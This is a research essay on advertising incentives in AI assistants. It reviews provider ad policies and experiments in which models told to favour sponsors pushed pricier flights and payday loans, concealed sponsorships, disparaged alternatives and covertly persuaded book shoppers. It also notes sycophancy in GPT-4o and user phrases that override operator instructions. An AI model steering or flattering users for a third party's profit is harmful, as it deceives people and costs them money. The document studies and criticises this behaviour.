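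"No current plans" was never a promise, so Google could drop it with little consequence. Weaker labels or vaguer answers may not hurt Google much in search either, since its own 2020 study predicted that significantly worse results would not reduce revenue. Google has more to lose with Gemini, because users can switch to another assistant more easily.

### Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity

Microsoft shows ads in Copilot below the answer and uses the whole conversation to choose them. Each ad is introduced by what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", which explains to the user why the ad is relevant. But if someone has mentioned dog hair and Copilot presents a vacuum as relevant to dog hair, the ad starts to resemble advice, even though it is in a separate box. Microsoft also sells Copilot to businesses, which is probably its best reason to keep advertisers from influencing the answers, because a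 company that pays for Copilot won't want its staff to get slanted advice about suppliers.

Meta has disclosed no paid placement in Meta AI's answers. It may use what people tell the assistant to choose posts and ads across its platforms, so a conversation about a new puppy could lead to ads for dog food on Instagram. Meta can therefore profit from a conversation without changing what the assistant recommends. It gains when users reveal more about themselves, which gives it a reason to build an assistant that asks personal questions and keeps people talking. An audit that looked only for sponsored products in the answers would miss this. Meta has also disclosed no commitment about how its assistant ranks products for advertisers, so it has few promises to break.

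Perplexity, a search company built around AI answers, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and dropped advertising in February 2026. Sponsored questions don't change the answer, but they influence what the user asks next, which is a form of redirection. Perplexity still shows product cards and lets people in the US buy directly from them. It says an algorithm ranks the listings and that advertisers can't pay to appear among related products, but the algorithm could still take Perplexity's profit on each sale into account. Perplexity doesn't have Google's market share or Meta's social networks to keep its users, so a scandal would probably hurt it more than it would hurt either of those companies.

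### Anthropic's pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* committed the company to keeping Claude free of ads. Users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations. Advertisers won't influence Claude's responses, and Claude won't include third-party product placements that the user didn't ask for.

Anthropic says that if a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. It says that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward time spent in the app, when "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one." It also expects advertising to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it. What Google did over the year fits that prediction well, but OpenAI's and Google's ads are still recent,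 and neither company has been shown to let advertisers change an answer.

Any user could prove that Anthropic had broken part of its pledge by taking a screenshot of a sponsored link in Claude. The part about influence on responses is as hard to verify as OpenAI's promise of answer independence, although Anthropic has no advertisers in Claude whose money could give it a reason to break the pledge.

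Anthropic's pledge to keep ads out of Claude reserves the right to "revisit this approach" and promises only that the company will be transparent about its reasons. Secretly taking money from advertisers would therefore damage its reputation far more than openly starting to sell ads, though ads could still drive away subscribers who chose Claude because it has none.

### Commissions on purchases

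Providers are also building ways to shop inside their assistants. Qiu and Mei list OpenAI's Instant Checkout, Microsoft's Copilot Checkout, Perplexity's Instant Buy and shopping features from Google and Meta. A provider that handles the purchase can charge the seller for it. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases and that products with this option would get no preference in its results. But when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout.

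A commission rewards persuasion more directly than an ad does. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about vacuums, 40 click through to vacuum A and 10 buy it. The provider then rewords its answers so that the same 40 people click but 20 buy. With invented prices, its revenue changes as follows:

| The seller pays | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per 1,000 views | $10 | $10 |
| $1 per click | $40 | $40 |
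| $5 per sale | $50 | $100 |

Sellers may later bid more for clicks that lead to more sales, so the other two methods can also reward persuasion, but more slowly.

Commissions have some advantages for the user. A provider paid by commission earns nothing when people click an ad by mistake. If it has to refund the commission when a buyer returns the product, it also has a reason to recommend something the buyer will keep. But it earns nothing when the best advice is not to buy anything, such as when the user's old vacuum only needs its filter washed. An ad paid by the view would bring in the same amount either way.

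A provider that charges every seller the same percentage still has a reason to favor more expensive products. At 5%, it earns $13.95 when it sells vacuum A for $279 and $9.50 when it sells vacuum B for $190. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser who loses $20 by recommending the wrong product would recommend A whenever it had at least a 39% chance of being the better match. With the same fixed fee for every sale, the threshold would be 50%.

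Unpaid recommendations from AI assistants already sell products well, so providers have good reason to want a share of the revenue. Qiu and Mei cite a 12-month analysis of 973 online shops in which visitors from unpaid ChatGPT links bought more often, and brought in more revenue per visit, than visitors from paid social media ads.

Anthropic's pledge has no explicit rule on commissions. The company wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish, on the principle that the user, not an advertiser, initiates them. A commission on a purchase the user asked for would satisfy that principle, but it would be harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer."

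### Whether subscriptions make an assistant honest

Subscriptions remove some reasons to slant an answer. The provider has no sponsor to please, and it loses more revenue when a subscriber leaves than when a free user does. With a flat monthly fee, longer conversations also raise its computing costs without bringing in more ad revenue.

But subscriptions still reward a provider for keeping users pleased. Suppose subscribers pay $20 a month and 5% of them cancel each month. The average subscription lasts 20 months and brings in $400. If a more flattering assistant reduced cancellations to 4%, the average subscription would last 25 months and bring in $500. The subscription revenue that discourages the provider from taking a sponsor's $5 therefore also gives it a $100 incentive to flatter each subscriber.

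In April 2025, before ChatGPT had any ads, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The episode shows that an assistant without ads can still tell people what they want to hear. It doesn't prove that subscription revenue caused the problem, since a provider with ads would collect the same feedback. Someone who is wrongly told that their business plan is sound could lose much more money than someone who buys a bad vacuum.

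A subscription company also has its own products to sell. If one more user in a hundred moves from a $20 plan to a $100 plan and stays for 20 months, the provider takes in an average of $16 more per user. The vacuum maker's deal earned the provider $1.75 per answer. Anthropic's pledge rules out *third-party* product placements, so that part of it doesn't cover Anthropic's own plans. Users can partly correct for a bias toward those plans because they know who makes the assistant, but they can't easily tell whether they need the larger plan.

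Enterprise contracts, Anthropic's other main source of revenue, raise a further problem because the paying customer may not be the person asking the question. If that customer is a retailer that wants its own goods promoted, the provider has a reason to satisfy it, even if the shopper would be better off buying elsewhere.

### Paying for people who won't subscribe

The best argument against relying on subscriptions is that many people can't or won't pay. Anthropic acknowledges that advertising lets companies offer email and social media for free. To widen access, it is relying on strong free models, discounts for nonprofits and training for educators in more than 60 countries, and it may add cheaper plans or regional prices. The discounts, training and lower prices help people who belong to an eligible institution or can afford a cheaper plan. Everyone else depends on how much free use Anthropic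 is willing to fund from its paying customers.

In Ji and colleagues' model, ads could fund better service for users who pay little or nothing, though premium subscribers may be worse off. Replacing the $3 billion a year that ChatGPT's ads bring in would take about 31 million new subscribers to OpenAI's $96-a-year plan. Many of ChatGPT's free users live in countries where $96 is a large share of a month's wages. For them, an assistant with labelled ads and honest answers is probably better than a much weaker one with no ads.

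## What models do when told to favour a sponsor

OpenAI says that advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic says the same about Claude. But businesses that build products on these companies' models can use the system prompt to tell the model to favour their sponsors. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to such instructions.

The researchers began by listing seven conflicts a sponsor can create between the user's interests and the company's. The model may recommend the more expensive of two equal products, interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor's alternative, describe the sponsor's product in flattering terms, fail to disclose the sponsorship, or hide a flaw. It may also send the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself, or recommend something harmful. Each breaks at least one of the philosopher Paul Grice's norms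 of cooperative conversation, which are that speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the situation requires.

### A $600 flight or a $1,350 one

In the main experiment, the model is an assistant on a flight-booking website. The researchers ask it, in the system prompt, to prioritize flights from three sponsoring airlines. A customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model has to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight costs between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other costs between $500 and $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsors at random each time.

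At the midpoints of the two price ranges, the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600. The sponsored flight is therefore more than twice as expensive, although it is described in the paper as almost twice as expensive. With a 10% commission, the website would earn $135 on the sponsored ticket, and the customer would pay $750 more than necessary.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two other wordings of the instruction, including one that asked the model to guide customers towards the sponsors, made no significant difference.

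Claude's results differed greatly between its two settings. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, Claude recommended the sponsored flight in about 0% of trials. Its 28% average across both settings implies that it did so in roughly 55% of trials without extended thinking. An operator that turned this feature off to save money would get an assistant that favours the sponsor much more often.

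### Richer customers get worse advice

Half of the simulated customers had well-paid jobs, such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney. The rest were people such as fast-food workers and single parents. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to the well-off customers 64% of the time and to the others 49% of the time. Some models had a much larger gap. DeepSeek-R1's rates were 97% and 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro's were 65% and 8%. (The paper gives other figures for Gemini in places, but these are the ones that fit its reported average.)

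Reasoning tended to widen the gap. It raised the rate for well-off customers by an average of 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for the others by 9 points, although the decrease was within the margin of error.

The well-off customers were travelling for a concert, a retreat or a holiday, while the others had to deal with a family problem or trouble at work. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the reason for the trip rather than money.

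A follow-up experiment isolated the effect of money by telling the model how much the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the website would earn. The researchers then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored ticket, c₀ the price of the other one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A high α means the model tends to pick the sponsor regardless of the amounts. A high β means its choice depends more on what the extra cost means to this customer, and a high γ means it depends more on the commission. Most models had a moderate or high α and responded to the customer's wealth, but responded less consistently to the commission.

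*Just Ask for a Table*, a replication by researchers at a German university, shows the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is how often the model recommended the sponsored flight:

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed the results, but the richest customers got the sponsored recommendation six to nine times as often as the poorest. The model mostly followed the instruction when the customer could afford the ticket, and apparently did not weigh the website's profit against the customer's loss. A sponsor that offers the operator more money can therefore expect more recommendations only if the operator also strengthens the instruction.

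When the customer could afford neither flight, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning still recommended the sponsored one in at least 93% of trials.

### Sponsors the customer did not ask about

In a second experiment, the customer named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Most models also brought up the sponsored flight, although they could have helped without mentioning it. The table includes the first experiment's results for comparison. The last three columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

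| Model | Recommends the dearer flight (first experiment) | Mentions the sponsored flight unasked | Describes it more favourably | Omits its price | Doesn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

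The figures for the second experiment are averages of the paper's detailed results, because some figures in its abstract and introduction cover only one condition. For example, the abstract's 94% for GPT-5.1 is how often the model mentioned the sponsor to poorer customers when it reasoned before answering.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers, but they did find biased emphasis. They chose sponsors at random, so an impartial assistant should have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time, even if it ignored that flight's higher price. Grok did so in 96% of cases.

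Of these five models, Claude was the least likely to recommend the sponsored flight and also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. In about 73% of its replies, it mentioned the sponsored flight without saying it was sponsored, compared with 37% for Grok. But Claude always gave the price and hardly ever praised the sponsored flight, and a customer who reads that a flight costs $750 more will probably ignore it. Grok was more likely to tell customers about the sponsorship, but it also promoted the sponsored flight to them.

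### Promoting payday loans

The third experiment gave models a more careful instruction, to promote sponsors when they believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". In one version, the sponsors were study services and the task was a maths problem that the model could solve itself. Every model solved the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a study service in 47% of its replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

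In the other version, the sponsors were two payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The user might be a few hundred dollars short on the rent, or unable to pay for a brother's insulin. Claude suggested the lenders in at most 1% of its replies, while each of the other nine models in this test did so in at least 60%. GPT-5.1 was among those nine, so a model that leaves out unnecessary ads may still include harmful ones.

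*Just Ask for a Table* reports even higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. However, the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. After reading 30 random replies, they estimated that this kind of error occurred less than 2% of the time. A sample of 30 is too small to establish that, because the true rate could be close to 10% even if none of the 30 contained an error. The models probably promoted the lenders very often, but the method isn't accurate enough to support a figure as precise as 200 out of 200.

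### What the replication confirmed

The German researchers repeated all the experiments with 12 models, two of which had been in the original study. On average, the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials and the two OpenAI models in 53%. The rates ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten open-weight models favoured the sponsor more often when the customer was well off.

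The replication confirms that a mild instruction can make many models recommend a much more expensive flight. It gives less support to the claim that most models do so most of the time. Only three of the 12 models did so more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study.

The two studies' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are 17 percentage points apart. The replication mistakenly compares its α of 0.81 with 0.86 in the original, which makes the gap look like five points. The original tables give α as a probability, 86%, while 0.81 is the value before σ converts it to a probability of 69%.

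The researchers' first attempt at the replication produced very different figures, and they traced the differences to details that the original paper does not describe. Both teams used another language model as a judge to classify replies. Three faults distorted the results:

- The researchers had limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A judge that reasons before it answers used them all up without reaching a verdict. The sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%.
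- Several models put their answer in a field that the software did not read, so it recorded a blank reply.
- The judge could see the model's private reasoning. If the word "sponsoring" appeared there, the judge treated the sponsorship as disclosed, although the customer would never have seen it. The measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship was 3%, against about 96% in the original.

The choice of judge still mattered after the researchers fixed these faults. Three judges read the same 1,000 replies and put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed more about disclosure. One judge found an undisclosed sponsor in 5% of the replies, and the others in 33% and 34%. The disclosure figures in the original study come from a single judge, so they are less reliable than its figures on which flight the model recommended.

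### What a customer can do about it

The replication also tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request. The percentages show how often models then recommended the sponsored flight:

| The customer adds | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
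| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations the most, but it also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well on the open-weight models, so the table itself may contribute little. GPT-4o's sponsored rate fell from 45% to 26% with a system prompt instruction to act only in the customer's interest, and to zero when the customer asked for the table.

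Customers will think to add any of this only if they know the assistant might be biased. It is also easier to ask for the cheapest flight than to specify what makes a vacuum cleaner good. A table can list only the products the assistant is given, so asking for one would not help on a website that leaves out the sponsor's competitors.

### Why models comply

Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over what users write. *Just Ask for a Table* attributes the effect of the sponsorship line partly to this training, and cites a 2024 proposal by Wallace and others for an explicit "instruction hierarchy" that ranks the system prompt above the user. Operators need something like this so that, for example, a bank's assistant follows a rule against revealing account details even when a customer tells it to ignore the rule.

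In the flight experiment, however, the instructions didn't openly conflict. The customer asked for a suggestion without saying what mattered most, so the only stated preference was the website's. When customers asked for the cheapest flight, most models gave it to them. Models also usually obeyed customers who told them to ignore the operator's preference, which a strict hierarchy should have prevented. The priority of the system prompt therefore explains why a sponsor's line has an effect, but not why customers can undo it so easily. A likely reason is that the line was only a suggestion. A firm order might be much harder to override.

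Whether a model favours a sponsor may also depend on whom it is supposed to be working for. In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied the party to whom a shopping agent is delegated, according to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). Wadi and Ma state their finding in their subtitle, "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders".

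Wu and colleagues similarly added a line telling the model to act only for the customer, only for the website, or equally for both. Most models shifted in the expected direction, though many were still far from ignoring the sponsor. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended the sponsored flight more often after almost every version of the line, and often in over 90% of trials even when it told them to serve only the customer. The paper doesn't explain why. An operator that wants an honest assistant can't assume that an instruction will work, and needs to test the model it uses.

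### Whether the models only did as they were told

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that these results show only that language models follow instructions, which it considers good for safety. It adds that the researchers equate the best flight with the cheapest, when a wealthy traveller might gladly pay more for Emirates than for British Airways.

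The point about quality is weak because the researchers chose the sponsors at random. The sponsored airline was as likely to be the worse of the two as the better one, so a preference for good airlines can't explain why models kept picking it at more than twice the price. That preference could explain why models suggested an expensive flight more readily to a surgeon, but not why they so often suggested the sponsor's.

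The point about obedience is stronger, since a website operator who tells an assistant to favour partner airlines should expect it to do so, and a human sales assistant would probably do the same. Wu and colleagues partly agree, arguing that both website operators and the companies that make the models should answer for the chatbots. But obedience doesn't explain everything the models did. They weren't told to keep the sponsorship secret, yet most of them usually did. The payday-loan instruction applied only when promotion was necessary for the user's benefit, so a model that sent someone with no rent money to a payday lender was hardly following it. Claude had the same instruction and almost never did this.

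OpenAI's Model Spec similarly lets a shop's assistant favour the shop's own goods, which is comparable to a booking site preferring its partners. But a model may not withhold information that matters to the user's decision unless the operator explicitly instructs it to. The booking site gave no such instruction, yet GPT-5.1 left out the sponsorship in 89% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. If a commission matters to the user's decision, that behaviour falls short of OpenAI's default.

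The payday-loan result is even harder to reconcile with those rules, which bar models from pushing a paid ChatGPT plan on someone who is short of money. GPT-5.1 did much less to protect users in financial trouble when another company stood to profit.

Anthropic's promise of an ad-free Claude covers its own assistant, so a customer who trusts Claude because it has no ads could still get sponsored suggestions from the same model on a booking site. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the payday lenders, but it brought up a sponsored flight in about three quarters of its replies to customers who had already chosen a different flight.

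Following an order doesn't always excuse a human agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent owes loyalty to the principal, the person it acts for, and may not profit from acting on that person's behalf. It discusses a platform that instructs its AI agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. If the customer is the principal, the agent would be disloyal to follow that instruction. If the agent works for the platform, it is doing its job, and the problem is that the customer may not know this.

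### Newer models and real products

AI companies have replaced the leading models in the original study with newer ones, and the replication did not retest Claude, Gemini, Grok or GPT-5. The trend between older and newer models can't predict how the replacements behave either, because it differed by model family. The larger and more advanced models treated customers much better in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, especially when the customers were well-off.

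Li tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, on a subtler task. The model chose a question to ask a simulated shopper, and a separate copy that knew nothing about the sponsor used the answer to recommend one of two products. When the first copy was told to remain helpful but also that the platform would benefit from the sale of one product, the recommendations stayed the same in all 40 cases.

Li then told the model to ask about the sponsor's main strength and avoid asking about its rival's. The recommender then chose the sponsored product in 70% of cases, up from 40%. Suppose the sponsor's vacuum is quieter, the rival's cleans better, and both have the same battery life. If the assistant asks whether noise or battery life matters more, a shopper who cares most about cleaning may truthfully answer "noise" and end up with the sponsor's vacuum. The conversation looks fair because the recommendation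 fits the answer. An AI judge checked 20 of these conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said.

The mild instruction had no effect, which is encouraging, but GPT-6 Sol might still fail the flight test. Li's instruction was gentler than a request to prioritize sponsors, and the copy that made the recommendation had no information about which product was sponsored. The test also used simple invented products, all built on the same template.

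*CAVEAT* (2026) found that a sponsor can influence a recent model without instruction from the operator. In its experiment, AI agents shopped on a simulated website that placed some products in labelled sponsored slots near the top of the results. The sponsored placement alone cut the rate at which GPT-5.6-Sol-low bought the best product from 100% to 63.3%. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. The agent could have re-sorted or filtered the results.

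None of these experiments tested an assistant that real customers use. Wu and colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves, so their results don't show that ChatGPT, which keeps its ads apart from its answers, favours advertisers. They influenced the models only through prompts, but a company could also train a model to prefer sponsors. The simulated customer could not ask a second question or check another website, and the results don't show how real people respond to such recommendations.

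The closest real equivalents to those in the experiments are the assistants that travel companies such as Expedia, Booking.com and Trip.com have introduced. The experiments don't show that any of these companies tells its assistant to favour sponsors. If one did, a one-sentence instruction could change which flight the assistant suggests, and customers would normally be unable to see it.

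## What users notice and what they buy

The flight experiments tested which tickets models recommended to simulated customers, so they don't show what real people would buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to keep, and secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

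### Five ways to sell a book

The catalogue contained 5,495 Kindle books with an average price of $7.40. Software picked the sponsored books at random as each participant browsed, so a sponsored book was as likely as any other to suit the reader. Someone who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Each participant shopped under one of five conditions. In the first, they used an ordinary search page that showed ten books at a time, with two unlabeled sponsored books at the top. In the second, they talked to an AI assistant that showed books in a carousel, put the sponsored one first and described them all neutrally. The third used the same carousel, but the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The fourth added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeled each of those "Sponsored". The fifth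 had no warning or label, and the researchers told the assistant to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
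| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Putting a book first had little effect on people's choices, and the difference between search and chat placement could easily be due to chance. In the *CAVEAT* experiment, an AI agent's purchases shifted much more when a website moved a product into a sponsored slot. People may therefore resist placement better than agents do, at least when they are looking at a handful of book covers.

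Persuasive wording influenced shoppers' choices more than placement did. For every 1,000 shoppers, first place in the carousel brought sponsors 68 more choices than chance would have, and persuasion added another 344. Sponsors that valued each choice at $5 would pay up to $340 for placement alone and up to $2,060 for both, so a provider that sold only placement would forgo most of that revenue.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between assistants running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Claude Opus 4.5 had often passed over the sponsor in the flight experiment, but the instruction there was much milder. Salvi and colleagues also had only about 80 people per model in each condition, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

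### Running down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues classified the assistants' book descriptions by 11 sales tactics and compared how often each tactic was used for sponsored books and for the others. In the open persuasion condition, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books. The assistants also more often linked those books to the reader's tastes (a gap of 65 points), made unverifiable claims about their acclaim (43) and cited their popularity (33). Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

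The assistants also attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them a flat, minimal description 42 points more often. Sponsored books got descriptions that were 67 words longer on average.

These negative tactics were the best predictors of a sale. A conversation in which the assistant hedged about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one was about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one in which it treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personal appeals. Praise did not predict sales, probably because almost every sponsored book got it. But the assistants chose their own tactics, so they may have hedged more with readers who were easier to persuade.

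For vacuum cleaners, this could mean three warm sentences about A and then, for B, "a decent budget option, though some owners find it loud". Every word about B might be true. *Just Ask for a Table* recommends a comparison table, which would leave less room for this uneven treatment because each product gets the same columns.

### Who noticed

Most participants noticed no bias or promotion, but those who did could usually identify the sponsored products. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any and, if so, which products they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the proportion of named products that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed nothing. In the open persuasion condition, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. Under hidden persuasion, the figures were 14.6% and 68.0%.

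Hiding the sales pitch cut both the provider's benefit from persuasion and its risk of detection by about 60%. Compared with only putting the sponsored book first, open persuasion added 34.4 points to the share of people choosing a sponsored book and 14.3 to the detection score, while hidden persuasion added 13.8 and 5.9. The raw totals make concealment look better for the provider, because sponsored choices fell by a third, from 61.2% to 40.7%, while the detection score fell by nearly half. But those totals include people who choose a sponsored book, or correctly name one, even when the assistant only puts it first.

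We can estimate what this is worth by applying the bending condition with the earlier example's assumptions of a $5 commission and an average loss of $12 for each user who notices. If every choice is a sale and the detection score is the share of users who notice, open persuasion brings in $1.72 per shopper and costs $1.72. Hidden persuasion brings in 69 cents and costs 71 cents, so both roughly break even. With a $10 commission, open persuasion would make a profit of $1.72 per shopper and hidden persuasion only 67 cents.

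On these figures, a provider that worries only about its own users gains nothing by hiding the persuasion. It has more reason to hide it from outsiders, because an auditor comparing shoppers' choices with and without the instruction would need about 30 people per group to detect open persuasion and about 180 to detect hidden persuasion. But users might be angrier about a deliberately concealed sales pitch, which would make getting caught worse for the provider.

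### Why labels changed so little

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the warning and labels would reduce persuasion. The rate fell by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point drop to a slight increase. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one. But even with a 12-point drop, labelled persuasion would still sway far more people than placement did.

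Labeling the sponsored books nearly doubled the detection score, to 35.1%, though it is surprising that the score wasn't higher. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the assistant's advice. Some may also have thought that a promotion they had been warned about didn't count as bias.

Another problem is that the label marks only the sponsored book, while the tactics that best predicted a sale were applied to the other books. Readers aren't told that a lukewarm sentence about another book is part of the promotion. The assistants used almost the same tactics whether or not the sponsored books were labeled, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

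Search users clicked noticeably fewer ads under a blunter label, but a search ad is a separate item that people can skip. A warning about the assistant itself may suit conversation better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in the UK discussed policy issues with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. One group saw no notice, and another saw the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content. Before chatting, a third group saw a notice that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion using facts, data and expert views. A shorter version stayed above and below the messages throughout. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive.

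That notice described the chatbot's goal, while the book readers learned only that theirs would promote some products. A shopper's equivalent would be a banner reading "This assistant has instructions to sell you vacuum A". The banner might work less well than the political notice did, because people probably expect an argument about politics. Someone who asks for a good vacuum wants advice and has less of an opinion to defend.

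For a provider, labelled persuasion could be the most attractive of the three kinds. In the book experiment, it produced 83% as many extra sponsored choices as unlabelled persuasion did, and a provider that discloses its sponsors has less to fear from journalists. Google's AI-written product explainers, Microsoft's "ad voice" and the sponsored agents that OpenAI is testing all combine a label with persuasive text, or could easily do so. Rules that only require a label would permit all of them.

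### Whether buyers regretted their choice

Salvi and colleagues also offered participants $1 instead of the book. Depending on the condition, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers take this as evidence that the assistants had really convinced participants, because people who had only given in to pressure should have taken the dollar more often.

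The test is too weak to support much of that. About two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most of them did not value their choice highly in any condition. With about 400 people per group, the test could also have missed a difference of six points. Because the software sponsored books at random, a persuaded reader lost little, while someone persuaded to buy a vacuum that costs $89 more and cleans worse would have more reason to regret it.

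The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share of people keeping the book fell by about 5 points, which was roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before. But the share also fell by 3.2 points when the assistant had only put a book first. Much of the reaction may therefore have been to the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. People who had seen labels reacted as strongly as those who hadn't, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

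People in all the chat conditions rated their experience higher than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them. A provider that relied on satisfaction ratings would not notice that its assistant was steering most users towards a sponsor.

### Ads inside ordinary answers

An earlier experiment found that people miss ads in a chatbot's answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot on OpenAI's models that inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from their messages. It matched the conversation to one of 576 topics, picked one of ten relevant products at random and worked it into the answer. The 179 participants got a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

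Even with the label, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Many noticed that the chatbot had mentioned a product but didn't think of it as advertising. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, while the label made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. When the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing, participants called it manipulative. The groups had only about 60 people each, so the differences in ratings are uncertain. If they hold up, a company that compared ratings for the labelled and unlabelled versions would conclude that it should remove the label.

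According to Tang's presentation *Ads That Talk Back*, only two participants clicked on the disclosure to find out more, while many more asked the chatbot to change its behaviour. One wrote, "Remove the portion about Nike, please." Users apparently expect to control ads by talking to the assistant, which would work only if it answered truthfully about its sponsors.

People object to such ads when asked about them in advance. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a survey of only 48 people, in which 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. By contrast, *Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) reports two online experiments in which adding text and image ads above, below, beside and inside a chatbot's answers did not reduce satisfaction or trust. This makes OpenAI's report that ads had no effect on trust in ChatGPT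 more believable, but it also means that a provider can't rely on user complaints to learn when ads have gone too far.

### Where readers prefer the ad

The least annoying place for an ad depends on whether the ad is labeled. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and made four versions of each answer, with the same ad in a different position in each version. Readers compared two versions at a time, with the ad labeled in half of the comparisons and unlabeled in the rest. A statistical model turned their choices into scores that add up to 1, so a position that readers neither liked nor disliked would score 0.25.

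| Position of the ad | Score without a label | Score with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

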